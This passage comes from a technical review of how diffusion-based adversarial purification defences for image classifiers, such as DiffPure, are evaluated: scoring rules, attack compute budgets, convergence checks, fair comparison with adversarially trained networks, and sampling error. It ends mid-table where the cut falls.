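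Repeated voting has a milder form of the same problem. An image that is misclassified after 30% of purifications has only a 5% chance of losing a majority vote over ten purifications, but a 99% chance of losing at least one of 100 separate votes. If the attack stops at the first lost vote, the majority-vote score will be too low as well.

Du and colleagues object to this kind of scoring because an attack can get credit for a lucky draw. They separate the attack from the test:

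1. Run the full attack and save one perturbed image for each original.
2. Purify each saved image again, with random draws that played no part in the attack.
3. Average the classifier's outputs over fifty purified copies and check the predicted label.

The evaluator can repeat the last two steps without running the attack again. For the energy-based defence, this test took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation. Repeating the steps also made the results more stable. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images, the results ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per saved image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with fifty.

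Du and colleagues used this procedure to check the 46.88% that DiffAttack reported for DiffPure. On their own images, a single fresh purification gave 55.49% and fifty gave 61.57%, a difference of about six points. Re-scoring can't explain the whole rise from 46.88%, because the original result came from a different run and probably different images.

Averaging over more purifications can help or hurt the defence, depending on the strength of the attack. With fifty purifications instead of one, accuracy rose by about six points under BPDA, to 86.08%, but fell by about two points under Du and colleagues' own PGD attack. Averaging corrects images that are misclassified only occasionally, and a weak attack leaves many of these. Under a strong attack, many images are misclassified in more than half of their purifications, so averaging makes the wrong answer more certain.

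The two groups disagree about scoring but got similar results when they combined several copies. Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% with majority voting, and Du and colleagues measured 41.76% with averaged outputs. They used different classifiers and images, so the match may be partly luck, but the choice between voting and averaging seems to matter little for DiffPure under a strong attack.

Scores are much harder to compare when the scoring rule is unclear. Kassis and colleagues repeated what they describe as Liu and colleagues' protocol, which counts an image as lost if any of 20 final purifications fails. They measured 30.86% for DiffPure, about 25 points below Liu and colleagues' result for the short attack. The comparison is fair only if Liu and colleagues' result used the same rule. This is doubtful, because their 48.93% under the long attack is close to what others measured with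 a single purification.

### Which rule fits which use?

The single-purification score suits a system that purifies each image once and allows the attacker one attempt. The score is noisy for any one image, but across the test set it is an unbiased estimate of how often the defence is right on that attempt, so Kassis and colleagues are too harsh in calling it statistically invalid. Averaging over many fresh purifications estimates the same quantity with less noise. They also object that a few fragile images can dominate this average, but each image can change it by at most $1/S$, as under the other rules.

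If an attacker can retry, the evaluator needs a worst-of-$N$ score, with $N$ equal to the number of attempts allowed. A score for ten attempts is not very informative about a system that allows a thousand. If attempts are unlimited, every image that has any chance of failure will eventually fail. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting an image gains the attacker nothing.

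These scores count any wrong label as a success, which may exaggerate the danger in practice. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to identify them as a particular employee needs one specific label, and random mistakes will rarely produce it. For this kind of attack, the evaluator should count only the label the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a spam filter to accept a message, any wrong label is the one they want, because there are only two.

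The majority-vote score applies if the deployed system classifies several purified copies and takes a vote. Voting greatly reduces how much an attacker gains by retrying. The image that fails in 10% of purifications has about a 65% chance of failing within ten single-purification attempts, but only about a 0.15% chance of failing in any of ten separate votes. DiffPure as published purifies each image once, so its majority-vote score describes a different and slower defence.

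## What does a sound attack cost, and what happens when the budget is too small?

Every improvement described so far increases the compute the attack needs. Exact gradients require the attacker to run each denoising step twice, and averaging over random purifications repeats the whole calculation many times per iteration. An evaluator without enough compute for all of this has to cut something, and most cuts make the defence look more robust than it is.

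### Counting the denoising steps

Suppose an attack runs for $K$ iterations and averages each gradient over $N$ purifications of $T$ denoising steps. An evaluator who attacks $S$ images and repeats the experiment $R$ times needs

$$C = K \cdot N \cdot T \cdot S \cdot R$$

denoising steps. Restarting the attack from several points multiplies the cost again.

Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 200 iterations, 20 purifications per gradient and 100 denoising steps per purification, or 400,000 denoising steps per image. One run on their 512 images takes about 205 million steps, and their three runs together take about 614 million. One run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 4 billion.

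These figures count each step once, in the forward direction. They exclude the backward pass and the recomputation that checkpointing requires. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation on purifications short enough for both methods.

PGD with 200 iterations on a static classifier needs only 200 forward and 200 backward passes per image. Attacking DiffPure takes 2,000 times as many passes, but a denoiser pass and a classifier pass can take different amounts of time. Croce and colleagues' timing of Yoon's defence gives a rough idea of the difference. One prediction uses 200 passes through the score network and ten through the classifier, and takes as long as 176 classifier passes, so each score-network pass takes about 0.8 times as long as a classifier pass.

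The time per step varies much more between purifiers. The energy-based defence that Du and colleagues attacked takes 1,500 steps per purification, 15 times as many as DiffPure, yet the attack on it took half as long, so each step took about a thirtieth of the time. The number of steps is a fair way to compare two attacks on the same defence, but comparing attacks on different defences requires measured times.

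### Measured times

Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on four workstations, each with three 12 GB graphics cards. An experiment with 100 attack iterations took nine days for DiffPure and four and a half days for the energy-based defence. They also timed three ways of computing the gradient for DiffPure on the same hardware. The last two columns of the table below scale those times up to the 510 images in their main experiments and to the full test set.

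| Gradient | Minutes per image | 510 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (shortened purifier) | 4 | 1.4 days | 28 days |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 18 | 6.4 days | 125 days |
| Adjoint method | 23 | 8.1 days | 160 days |

Nine days for 510 images is about 25 minutes per image rather than 18, so these times are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues' attack has twice as many iterations, so if the shorter attack takes 18 minutes per image, theirs would take about 36, or about 13 days for one run on 512 images. Three runs would take over five weeks.

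The adjoint method was the slowest of the three. Checkpointing also saves memory, takes less time and gives the correct gradient. Du and colleagues say that larger batches could make the adjoint method slightly faster. Even so, there is little reason to use it to attack DiffPure.

The surrogate is a more reasonable compromise. It was 4.5 times as fast as the exact gradient, and on CIFAR-10 it probably weakens the attack by only a few points. An evaluator could use it to choose the step size and loss, then run the final attack with exact gradients.

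Needing this much compute limits what researchers test. Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on 512 images. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images and gave no error bars, citing the compute required. Li and colleagues didn't have enough compute for full ImageNet, so they used a version with 100 classes. They also left out a rival defence that classifies images with the diffusion model itself, because it takes thousands of times as much compute as DiffPure.

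Scoring an adversarial image takes much less compute than creating it. Scoring a finished image with 50 fresh purifications needs no gradients, while an attack of 100 iterations with 20 runs each needs 2,000 purifications and a backward pass through every one. Because of this difference, re-scoring saved images was nearly thirty times faster than the standard evaluation in Du and colleagues' test. Using fewer purifications for the final score therefore saves an evaluator little time.

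### Savings that leave the attack intact

Better software can make an attack faster without changing it. Kassis and colleagues purify the copies for each gradient in parallel and stop attacking an image once the attack has succeeded. Together these changes made their attack up to 41 times faster. Parallel purification takes the same number of denoising steps but makes better use of the graphics card, as long as the copies fit in its memory.

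Early stopping saves the most computation when the defence is weak. If the attack succeeds on half the images at iteration 10 of 100 and never succeeds on the other half, it still uses 55% of the full budget. Stopping early also creates the scoring problems described above, because a single unlucky purification can end the attack. An evaluator could avoid them by requiring the attack to succeed on a batch of fresh purifications before stopping.

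The evaluator can also shorten the defence. Li and colleagues attacked the same short purifier they tested, so the gradient matched the defence exactly, unlike in a surrogate attack. With deterministic denoising, cutting the steps from 100 to five barely changed robust accuracy (41.21% and 42.16%) and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. The attack on the five-step version needs 20,000 denoising steps per image, and Li and colleagues describe the computation it requires as comparable to AutoAttack's.

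This works only if the short defence is as good as the long one. With DiffPure's usual random denoising, robust accuracy fell from 45.83% with 100 steps to 41.02% with ten and 31.25% with five. Accuracy fell because the defence itself got worse, since the shorter purifier also damages clean images. Results for a five-step random purifier are therefore weak evidence about DiffPure as published.

Using the less compute-intensive test, Li and colleagues tried six noise levels with less than a third of the compute needed to attack the full-length defence once. Raising the noising time $t^*$ from 0.1 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Nie and colleagues, who attacked with the adjoint method, had found that robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations peaked at $t^*=0.075$ and then fell. The two studies denoised differently, so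 their results aren't directly comparable, but a weak attack may have led Nie and colleagues to choose the wrong noise level as well as overestimate robust accuracy.

### How a smaller budget flatters the defence

In Liu and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, raising the number of purifications per image during the attack from 20 to 200 lowered accuracy by 13 points, and raising it to 4,000 lowered accuracy by another 7. An evaluator who stopped at 20 purifications would have overestimated DiffPure's robustness by at least 20 points.

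Too few iterations leave the perturbation unfinished. With a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel value needs four steps in the same direction to reach the limit. If the first steps took it to the wrong limit, it needs eight more to reach the opposite one. Noisy gradients slow this down because many steps cancel out.

More iterations can't fully make up for too few runs per gradient. In the earlier example, a pixel value's gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across purifications. Once the attack has pushed the value towards the correct limit, later steps with the wrong sign repeatedly move it back. The table shows where the value settles on average after many iterations, as a share of the allowed change.

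| Runs per gradient | Average change in the right direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 97% |

With one run per gradient, the attack changes this pixel value by less than half of the permitted amount on average, however long it continues. A smaller step size helps because the errors average out over more steps. With steps of 0.5/255, the value settles at 83% of the limit even with one run per gradient, but the attack needs about four times as many iterations to cover the same distance. Evaluators therefore need to choose the number of iterations, the number of runs per gradient and the step size together.

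An earlier attack on DiffPure may have had too small a budget. In 2023, Huanran Chen and colleagues used checkpointed gradients and measured 53.52% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues, who include Chen, measured 45.83% and say that the earlier attack used too few iterations or too few runs per gradient. The two results come from different experiments, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

Restarts matter because PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and another starting point may lead to a higher one. Suppose only 30% of starting points lead to a perturbation that fools the defence. A single attempt fails 70% of the time, while five independent attempts all fail only 17% of the time. Five restarts also take five times as much computation, which can add weeks when the defence uses a purifier.

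For a randomised defence, the evaluator should use one set of purifications to choose the best restart and a fresh set to score it. Otherwise a restart can be counted as successful only because of lucky random draws.

Approximating gradients differs from other ways of making an attack less demanding, because extra computation elsewhere doesn't correct the errors. With the same number of iterations and runs per gradient, DiffPure's accuracy was 27.5 points higher under Lee and Kim's adjoint attack than under their surrogate attack, even though the surrogate used a fifth as many denoising steps per purification. Averaging over runs removes random errors from the gradient, but not a systematic error that every run shares.

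All these cuts weaken the search for the best perturbation, so they tend to raise measured accuracy, though not for every image or every run. A shorter attack can happen to end on a more effective perturbation, and averaging more runs can point the attack in the wrong direction when different purifications need different perturbations.

Other ways of saving compute make the result less precise without biasing it for or against the defence. Scoring each finished image with one purification instead of fifty adds noise to an estimate of single-purification accuracy, as does testing a smaller random subset of images. Early stopping, however, can make a defence look worse than it is. When compute is limited, it is usually better to run a strong attack on fewer images than a weak one on many, because readers can see a wide margin of error in the results but can't see the bias from a weak attack.

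### Checking that the budget is large enough

An evaluator can test whether the attack budget is large enough by increasing it and checking whether accuracy continues to fall. Li and colleagues did this for DiffPure, first doubling the runs per gradient and then the iterations.

| Iterations | Runs per gradient | Denoising steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 400,000 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |
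| 200 | 40 | 800,000 | 45.64% ± 1.14 |
| 400 | 20 | 800,000 | 46.16% ± 1.33 |

Neither change made a measurable difference. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, so a further fall of a point or two could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. If all three settings had three full runs on 512 images, the table took about 3 billion denoising steps, three quarters of the number needed for one run on the whole test set.

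Two doublings are a modest check. Doubling the number of runs reduces the error in the gradient by only 29%, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Plotting accuracy against a wider range of budgets, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs per gradient and 25 to 400 iterations, would show whether accuracy has levelled off.

With a fixed step size, one attack can cover every iteration count in such a plot, which saves compute. A 400-iteration attack passes through the same images as a 25-iteration attack, so the evaluator can save the perturbed image at several points and score them all afterwards. This doesn't work for self-tuning PGD, whose step sizes depend on the total number of iterations. Each number of runs per gradient still needs a separate attack. Testing 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs per gradient on 100 images, with 200 iterations each, takes 150 million denoising steps,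 fewer than Li and colleagues' basic attack on 512 images.

The evaluator should use the same images at every budget, to avoid variation between image sets, and count how many change from correct to incorrect. Each point on the curve should also use fresh purifications, preferably many per image, because a single one adds enough noise to hide a small drop in accuracy.

A loss curve is a useful supplement but can flatten too early. Some images may still be close to the decision boundary and change label after the average loss has settled. Du and colleagues show one image for which the loss settles after about 20 attack iterations, and they ran their CIFAR-10 attacks for 100. We can't tell from one image how many others need longer.

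A smaller budget can be enough if the evaluator uses it well. Kassis and colleagues' attack on DiffPure used ten iterations with 128 runs per gradient, or 1,280 purifications for each gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. Even if both attacks in AutoAttack's randomised version ran on every image, the total would be 2,560, compared with 4,000 for Li and colleagues. The results differ by about two points, though the images and probably the classifiers were different.

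The evaluator has to repeat the check for each new defence. A purifier that adds more randomness needs more runs per gradient, and a budget that suffices for CIFAR-10 may be too small for ImageNet. On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues averaged over 16 runs instead of up to 128, and Du and colleagues halved the number of iterations to 50. A larger budget may lower the accuracy they measured there.

### What a plateau leaves open

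When accuracy stops falling, a different attack might still lower it even though more of the same attack won't. PGD with the adjoint method could run for a thousand iterations and level off far above the accuracy that a surrogate or exact gradient reaches, because the errors in the adjoint method's gradients don't shrink as the budget grows.

Exact gradients don't remove this uncertainty. For the original energy-based defence, the exact gradient was no better than BPDA's, and more iterations would not have improved the gradient. A flat curve for that model would have looked reassuring without showing whether a better attack existed.

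Step size can also determine where an attack levels off. Du and colleagues attacked the retrained energy-based defence using BPDA with two versions of PGD, one that tunes its own step size and one that keeps it fixed, both averaging over 20 runs. When scored on one purification per image, the defence kept 56.67% accuracy against the self-tuning version and 44.14% against the fixed-step version. With fifty purifications per image, the gap shrank to about five points. The self-tuning version is normally considered more reliable, but an evaluator who tried only that version would have reported the higher accuracy.

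A convergence check therefore needs to vary the attack as well as increase its budget. The evaluator can change the loss, the step size, the starting point or how the attack combines gradients from different purifications, and see whether any change lowers accuracy further. The attack should also pass two easy tests. It should quickly fool the classifier without the purifier, and it should fool the full defence on nearly every image when the perturbation limit is very large. If it fails either test, the plateau probably reflects a fault in the attack.

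Evaluators can search much more thoroughly for attacks when the purifier is short. With the 400,000 denoising steps that Li and colleagues used on each image, an evaluator could attack the five-step deterministic purifier using 80,000 purifications instead of 4,000. That is enough to run the usual attack from twenty different starting points, or with several losses and step sizes. If accuracy stayed near 42% throughout, that would be stronger evidence of robustness than a plateau under one kind of attack, but it would not be proof, because none of these searches covers every perturbation within the limit.

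## How can purification be compared fairly with a classifier that runs once?

In 2022, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about five percentage points higher than that of the best comparable adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues later found that its robust accuracy was 28 points lower than that of another such network, with the same perturbation limit. Better attacks on DiffPure account for most of the reversal, although adversarially trained networks had also improved. But testing both kinds of defence with sound attacks isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because they also differ in compute, training and purpose.

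### What differs between the two sides

The table shows one static network from Li and colleagues' comparison beside DiffPure with deterministic denoising. Both use a WideResNet-70-16 classifier.

| | Static network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Network passes per prediction | 1 | 6 (five denoising steps, then the classifier) |
| Training | adversarial examples within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, with about 50 million generated images | clean images only |
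| Attack | AutoAttack | PGD with exact gradients, 200 iterations, 20 runs per gradient |
| Clean accuracy | 93.25% | 92.5% |
| Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | 70.72% | 42.2% |
| Robust accuracy, $\ell_1$ limit of 12 | 8.48% | 44.3% |
| Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ limit of 1 | 28.98% | 60.8% |

The static network does far better than DiffPure against the type of perturbation it was trained on, but far worse against the other two types. A results table with only the $\ell_\infty$ row would show only one of these results.

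The difference in training data matters less than it seems to. Many tables separate networks trained with extra images from those trained without, and Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with networks trained without them. But the 50 million extra images came from diffusion models, and DiffPure needs a diffusion model too. The static network benefits from one during training, while DiffPure runs one for every prediction. If both diffusion models learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, neither defence uses extra real photographs.

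Clean accuracy matters because a defence can often give up some of it to gain robustness. The two defences in the table have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the comparison is fair on this point. Adding more noise doesn't close DiffPure's robustness gap. At the noisiest setting Li and colleagues tried, DiffPure was about 15 points less robust than an older static network with similar clean accuracy, which kept 64.26% accuracy under attack.

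### Why the same attack is an unequal test

Using the same attack on both defences can be unfair, because an attack can suit one kind of defence and not the other. AutoAttack is strong against static networks, but on a randomised defence a single chance result from the purification can end it early. PGD with EOT avoids that problem by averaging gradients over several runs. On a static network, however, every run gives the same gradient, so the attack reduces to ordinary PGD with one loss.

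Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, ran both attacks and found that adversarially trained networks looked better under PGD with EOT, while purifiers looked better under AutoAttack. The table gives examples for the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The AutoAttack result for the first network comes from Li and colleagues, who report exactly the same clean accuracy for it as Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues took DiffPure's results from earlier evaluations.

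| Defence | WideResNet classifier | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network (Gowal, 2020) | 70-16 | 68.66% | 65.92% |
| Static network (Gowal, 2021) | 70-16 | 69.03% | 66.11% |
| DiffPure | 28-10 | 46.84% | 70.64% |
| AGDM | 28-10 | 64.06% | 78.12% |

Both static networks beat both purifiers under PGD with EOT, but the order reverses under AutoAttack. Part of DiffPure's 24-point gap between the two attacks comes from how the gradients were computed, since the AutoAttack result used the adjoint method and the PGD result used a surrogate.

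AGDM is Lin and colleagues' own defence. It guides each denoising step with a second classifier, $f_\phi$. If an ordinary step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, AGDM moves the mean to

$$\mu + \Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t) - \Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D\big(f_\phi(x'),f_\phi(x_t)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the image as received, $x_t$ the partly denoised image, $y$ a label and $D$ a distance between the guide's outputs. The first added term makes the guide more confident in the label, and the second keeps its output close to its output on the original input. Lin and colleagues train the guide on adversarial examples so that an attacker can't easily mislead it. AGDM is therefore partly an adversarially trained defence, and a fair table would also show how robust the guide is without the diffusion model.

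### The worst result over several attacks

Lin and colleagues propose judging each defence by its lowest accuracy across the attacks. This is the right rule, since each result is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy. The lowest accuracies come from AutoAttack for the static networks and from PGD for the purifiers.

They say that AGDM still beats every static network and purifier by this rule, but the evidence is thin. Their figures imply that the best static network in that comparison, which has the same small architecture, had about 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. AGDM's 64.06% is higher by the equivalent of three images in a test of 512. Elsewhere they list static networks with 70.69% and 71.07% under AutoAttack. AGDM's lowest result is well below both, even with the larger classifier (66.41%).

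Lin and colleagues also tested AGDM in different settings, with 70 noising steps against AutoAttack and 100 against PGD. A worst case over attacks is meaningful only if the defence is the same in every test, because an attacker faces only the deployed version. With less noise, AGDM might well have scored below 64.06% under PGD.

Another reason the 64.06% is provisional is that AGDM is a guided purifier, and attack code easily omits the part of the gradient that runs through the guidance, as Kassis and colleagues found with other guided defences.

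An evaluator can also apply the rule to individual images, counting an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. This gives a lower accuracy than the worst single attack whenever different attacks succeed on different images. Croce and colleagues did this for a version of Kang's defence built on a large static network. The defence's reported accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack and 65.02% under perturbations transferred from the static network. Combining the two attacks image by image gave 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the static network alone.

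For a randomised defence, the evaluator should choose the most damaging perturbation and score it on separate purifications, as with restarts.

### Equal budgets or the strongest known attacks

There are two sensible ways to decide how hard to attack each defence. Giving both attacks the same compute shows which defence holds up better against an attacker with a fixed amount of compute. Using the strongest known attack on each defence gives the best available estimate of its robustness against an attacker with unlimited compute.

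Giving every attack the same compute budget favours slow defences. If a denoiser pass took as long as a classifier pass, the forward passes in a 200-iteration attack on a static network would be enough to purify an image with DiffPure only twice, which is too few for an attack to make much progress. Conversely, Li and colleagues' budget for attacking DiffPure would cover about 2,000 such attacks on a static network, and few of those restarts would find anything new.

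Li and colleagues chose the strongest attack for each side. For purifiers, they checked this choice and found that PGD with EOT was more effective than versions of AutoAttack and two other attacks that also averaged over the randomness. Choosing the strongest attack for each side is the better way to rank defences by robustness, although it has its own bias towards new purifiers. Researchers have attacked standard static networks in similar ways for years, whereas a new purifier may have been tested only against its authors' attacks. DiffPure's accuracy fell by more than 20 points once other groups had worked on it, so a new purifier that narrowly beats a static network has probably not yet been tested against its strongest attack.

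Purifiers with few steps nearly remove the conflict between using the strongest attack on each side and giving both attacks equal compute. Li and colleagues' attack on a five-step purifier takes about as much compute as AutoAttack on a classifier.

### What the leaderboard excludes

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, can't provide a fair comparison between purifiers and classifiers that run once. Croce and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it excludes models that have zero input gradients, use randomness or optimise during inference. DiffPure uses randomness, so it doesn't qualify. A purifier could avoid the rule against randomness by fixing its random numbers, but attackers would then know them, and simpler methods related to DiffPure lost nearly all their robustness when attackers knew theirs.

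These rules keep the rankings reliable, because a standard attack is informative only for defences it was designed to test. For example, Kang's defence scored 71.28%, higher than the 71.07% that Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 for the strongest CIFAR-10 network in their comparison with RobustBench entries, but it turned out to be weaker than the network it was built on. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may hold back useful work on other kinds of defence.

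Lin and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance on RobustBench for AGDM, based on its 78.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But the 2022 rules exclude randomised purifiers, and AGDM's accuracy was 14 points lower in their own PGD test.

### Comparing at the same inference compute

Croce and colleagues stress that evaluators should weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. If a purifier needs a hundred network passes per image, a defender could instead use that computation to run a larger network or several networks combined. A fair comparison is therefore with the best static system that takes as long to run as the purifier.

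An evaluator can also match compute by shortening the purifier. Li and colleagues tested versions with as few as one denoising step, but they didn't report robust accuracy for the shortest random versions, which misclassified most clean images.

| Sampler and measure | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, robust accuracy | 41.41% | 41.02% | 42.16% | 41.02% | 41.21% |
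| Deterministic, clean accuracy | 91.80% | 91.79% | 92.38% | 92.18% | 93.50% |
| Random, robust accuracy | – | – | 31.25% | 41.02% | 45.83% |
| Random, clean accuracy | 17.58% | 29.10% | 68.75% | 84.77% | 90.49% |

With the deterministic sampler, one step is practically as robust as a hundred. The denoiser predicts all the noise in the noised image $x_t$ at once, and the defence subtracts it:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

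Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ gives the share of the original signal left after noising. The random sampler adds new noise as it runs, and a few steps are not enough to remove it.

The full-length random purifier runs the denoiser 99 more times per image than the one-step deterministic version, yet it is only 4.4 points more robust and its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower.

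A larger static network uses extra compute much more efficiently. WideResNet-70-16 has 2.5 times as many layers as WideResNet-28-10 and is 1.6 times as wide. It needs roughly seven times as much computation, because the computation in a convolution grows with the square of the width. In Lin and colleagues' PGD tests, one training method reached 66.01% accuracy on the smaller network and 69.03% on the larger one.

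If a denoiser pass takes about as long as a pass through the smaller classifier, as the timings of Yoon's defence suggest, DiffPure with a hundred steps uses as much compute as about 100 passes through that classifier. The larger static network uses as much as about seven and keeps 66.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with DiffPure's 46.84% under PGD. With the remaining compute, the defender could run 13 more large networks and average their outputs. An attacker could differentiate through this ensemble exactly, so it would be much easier to test than a purifier. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an ensemble, so the size of any gain is unclear, but the single large network already has higher accuracy than DiffPure on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

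The most direct comparison at similar compute is between a static network and a one-step purifier, which adds one denoiser pass to the classifier. In a separate test with WideResNet-70-16, one-step DiffPure had 43.0% robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, 45.2% under $\ell_1$ and 59.6% under $\ell_2$. These results are close to the five-step results in the first table, so DiffPure's weakness on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and its strength on the others depend little on how much computation it uses.

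### Is a high attack cost itself protection?

Some researchers count the time an attack takes as part of the defence. Yeh and colleagues designed a purifier partly to make attacks slower. It sends each image along two diffusion paths, changing the colours to match a training image before one of them, and then repeats the process. An attacker has to compute gradients through both paths.

Attacking one image with PGD and EOT took about 22,700 seconds (6.3 hours) against Yeh and colleagues' defence, compared with about one hour against DiffPure. Yeh and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to save time must use fewer iterations or average over fewer runs, which weakens the attack. In a separate timing test, their two-path design roughly doubled the defender's time, from 35 to 73 seconds, and tripled the attacker's, from about 2,500 to 7,500 seconds. This fits Croce and colleagues' suggestion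 that extra computation by the defender might require even more from the attacker. But the timings varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 seconds for the defender.

The ratio of attack time to defence time was 71 for DiffPure and 103 for the two-path defence. Neither ratio is unusual, since PGD with 200 iterations on a static network makes 400 forward and backward passes, while the defender makes one forward pass. Purification mainly increases the computation for both attacker and defender.

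The defender also purifies every image, including harmless ones. A service that purifies a million images a day with DiffPure runs 100 million denoising steps. Li and colleagues' attack uses 400,000 for one image. Even if backward passes and recomputation quadruple the attack's computation, it is less than 2% of what the defender uses in a day.

Attackers can often avoid much of the extra computation that purification requires. Yeh and colleagues computed their attack with as many denoising steps as the defence uses, but Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure effectively using a surrogate with a fifth as many. Croce and colleagues did something similar with Wu's defence, which adjusts each input in 20 steps. They computed perturbations on a five-step version and tested them on the full one. For one underlying network, this reduced accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 54.1% when they computed the perturbations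 on the network without the defence. The undefended network's own accuracy under attack was 45.0%, so the five-step version was enough to remove nearly all of the defence's apparent benefit.

Transfer doesn't always work this well. When Croce and colleagues transferred perturbations from the static network, Hwang's defence kept 62.0% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A direct attack, which takes more computation, reduced accuracy to 29.1%.

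An attacker can also reuse a successful image. If it fools the defence in 60% of purifications, each further success takes fewer than two submissions on average, and the attacker doesn't have to repeat the original computation. Hardware also gets cheaper, so an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable in a few years, while the defence stays the same.

Making attacks slow or expensive does protect in narrower cases. An attacker may need a new perturbation within seconds, for example for a live video feed, or may want to alter thousands of images that are each worth very little. The time or money needed per successful image is a useful measure in these cases, but it should be reported alongside robust accuracy and doesn't justify accepting a weak attack. Slow or expensive attacks also make robust accuracy harder to measure. Yeh and colleagues' defence kept 93.75% accuracy under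 DiffAttack, but they explain that the attack computed gradients through only one of the two paths. They also acknowledge that their approximate gradients may overstate the defence's robustness.

### Where purification has the better case

Purification makes most sense when nobody can retrain the classifier. The right baseline is then the undefended network, which had 97.02% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised robust accuracy to between 42% and 61% across the three types of attack. Li and colleagues suggest putting purifiers in front of large vision-language models in the same way, because adversarial training would be very expensive for them.

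Their own defence, ADBM, fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn noised adversarial images back into clean ones. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model and leaves the classifier unchanged. With five denoising steps, ADBM improved on DiffPure by 5.5 points for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, 5.3 for $\ell_1$ and 2.5 for $\ell_2$, although the fine-tuning used only $\ell_\infty$ examples. When a purifier fine-tuned with one classifier was used with two others, it worked about as well as purifiers fine-tuned for those two.

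Purification also has an advantage against perturbations that a static network has not seen in training. The $\ell_1$ limit of 12 allows an attacker to change 12 of the 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can add up to a total change of 96, but it is spread thinly over the image. Networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations kept only 8% to 12% accuracy against $\ell_1$ perturbations, compared with 44.3% for DiffPure and 49.6% for ADBM.

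Li and colleagues average their results over the three attack types, giving 36.06% for the static network in the first table, 49.1% for DiffPure and 53.5% for ADBM. This ranking depends on giving each type equal weight. If $\ell_\infty$ attacks made up more than about 54% of the total and the other two types were equally common, the static network would beat DiffPure, and above about 62% it would also beat ADBM. But an attacker who knows the defence will choose the type that works best against it. Purification then clearly wins, as the static network scores at most 8.48%, compared with at most 42.2% for DiffPure and at most 47.7% for ADBM.

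A static network trained on several types of perturbation would be a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues list some older ones, all using a ResNet-50. The one most robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations kept 40.0% accuracy against them and 33.9% against $\ell_2$ perturbations, with the same perturbation limits as in Li and colleagues' tests. DiffPure kept 42.2% and 60.8% under a stronger attack, but with a larger classifier. Its advantage therefore nearly disappears for $\ell_\infty$ and remains large for $\ell_2$, though newer training methods that use generated images might reduce that gap too.

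A static network trained against the exact threat it is tested on is usually more robust than a purification defence. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the static WideResNet-28-10 networks kept between 83.75% and 86.14% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, while DiffPure kept 79.45%.

Purifiers also do well against attackers who can only submit images and see the outputs. On SVHN, Li and colleagues found that DiffPure kept about 92% accuracy and ADBM about 93% under three such attacks, almost the same as on clean images. The best static network kept between 67% and 80%. These attacks compare the outputs for slightly different images, and a purifier's random noise can hide the differences. This helps protect a private system, but the protection may not last if the attacker can guess which public diffusion model the defence uses and build a copy to attack.

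## What can a random subset of test images show?

Attacks on DiffPure take so long that evaluators usually use a few hundred of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Nie and colleagues picked 512 at random and used the same set for nearly all their robustness tests. Other evaluations of DiffPure have used from about 60 to 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 for much of their study of nine test-time defences.

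A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of what the same attack would leave on the full test set. But another random subset would give a slightly different figure, and this uncertainty is the sampling error. If the defence keeps a share $p$ of all images under the attack, and the evaluator tests $n$ of them, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of random subsets give a result within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For 46% accuracy on 512 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.46\times0.54/512}=0.022$, so the 95% interval is about ±4.3 percentage points. The table applies the formula to some of the results above.

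| Evaluation | Images | Robust accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 70.64% | ±3.9 |
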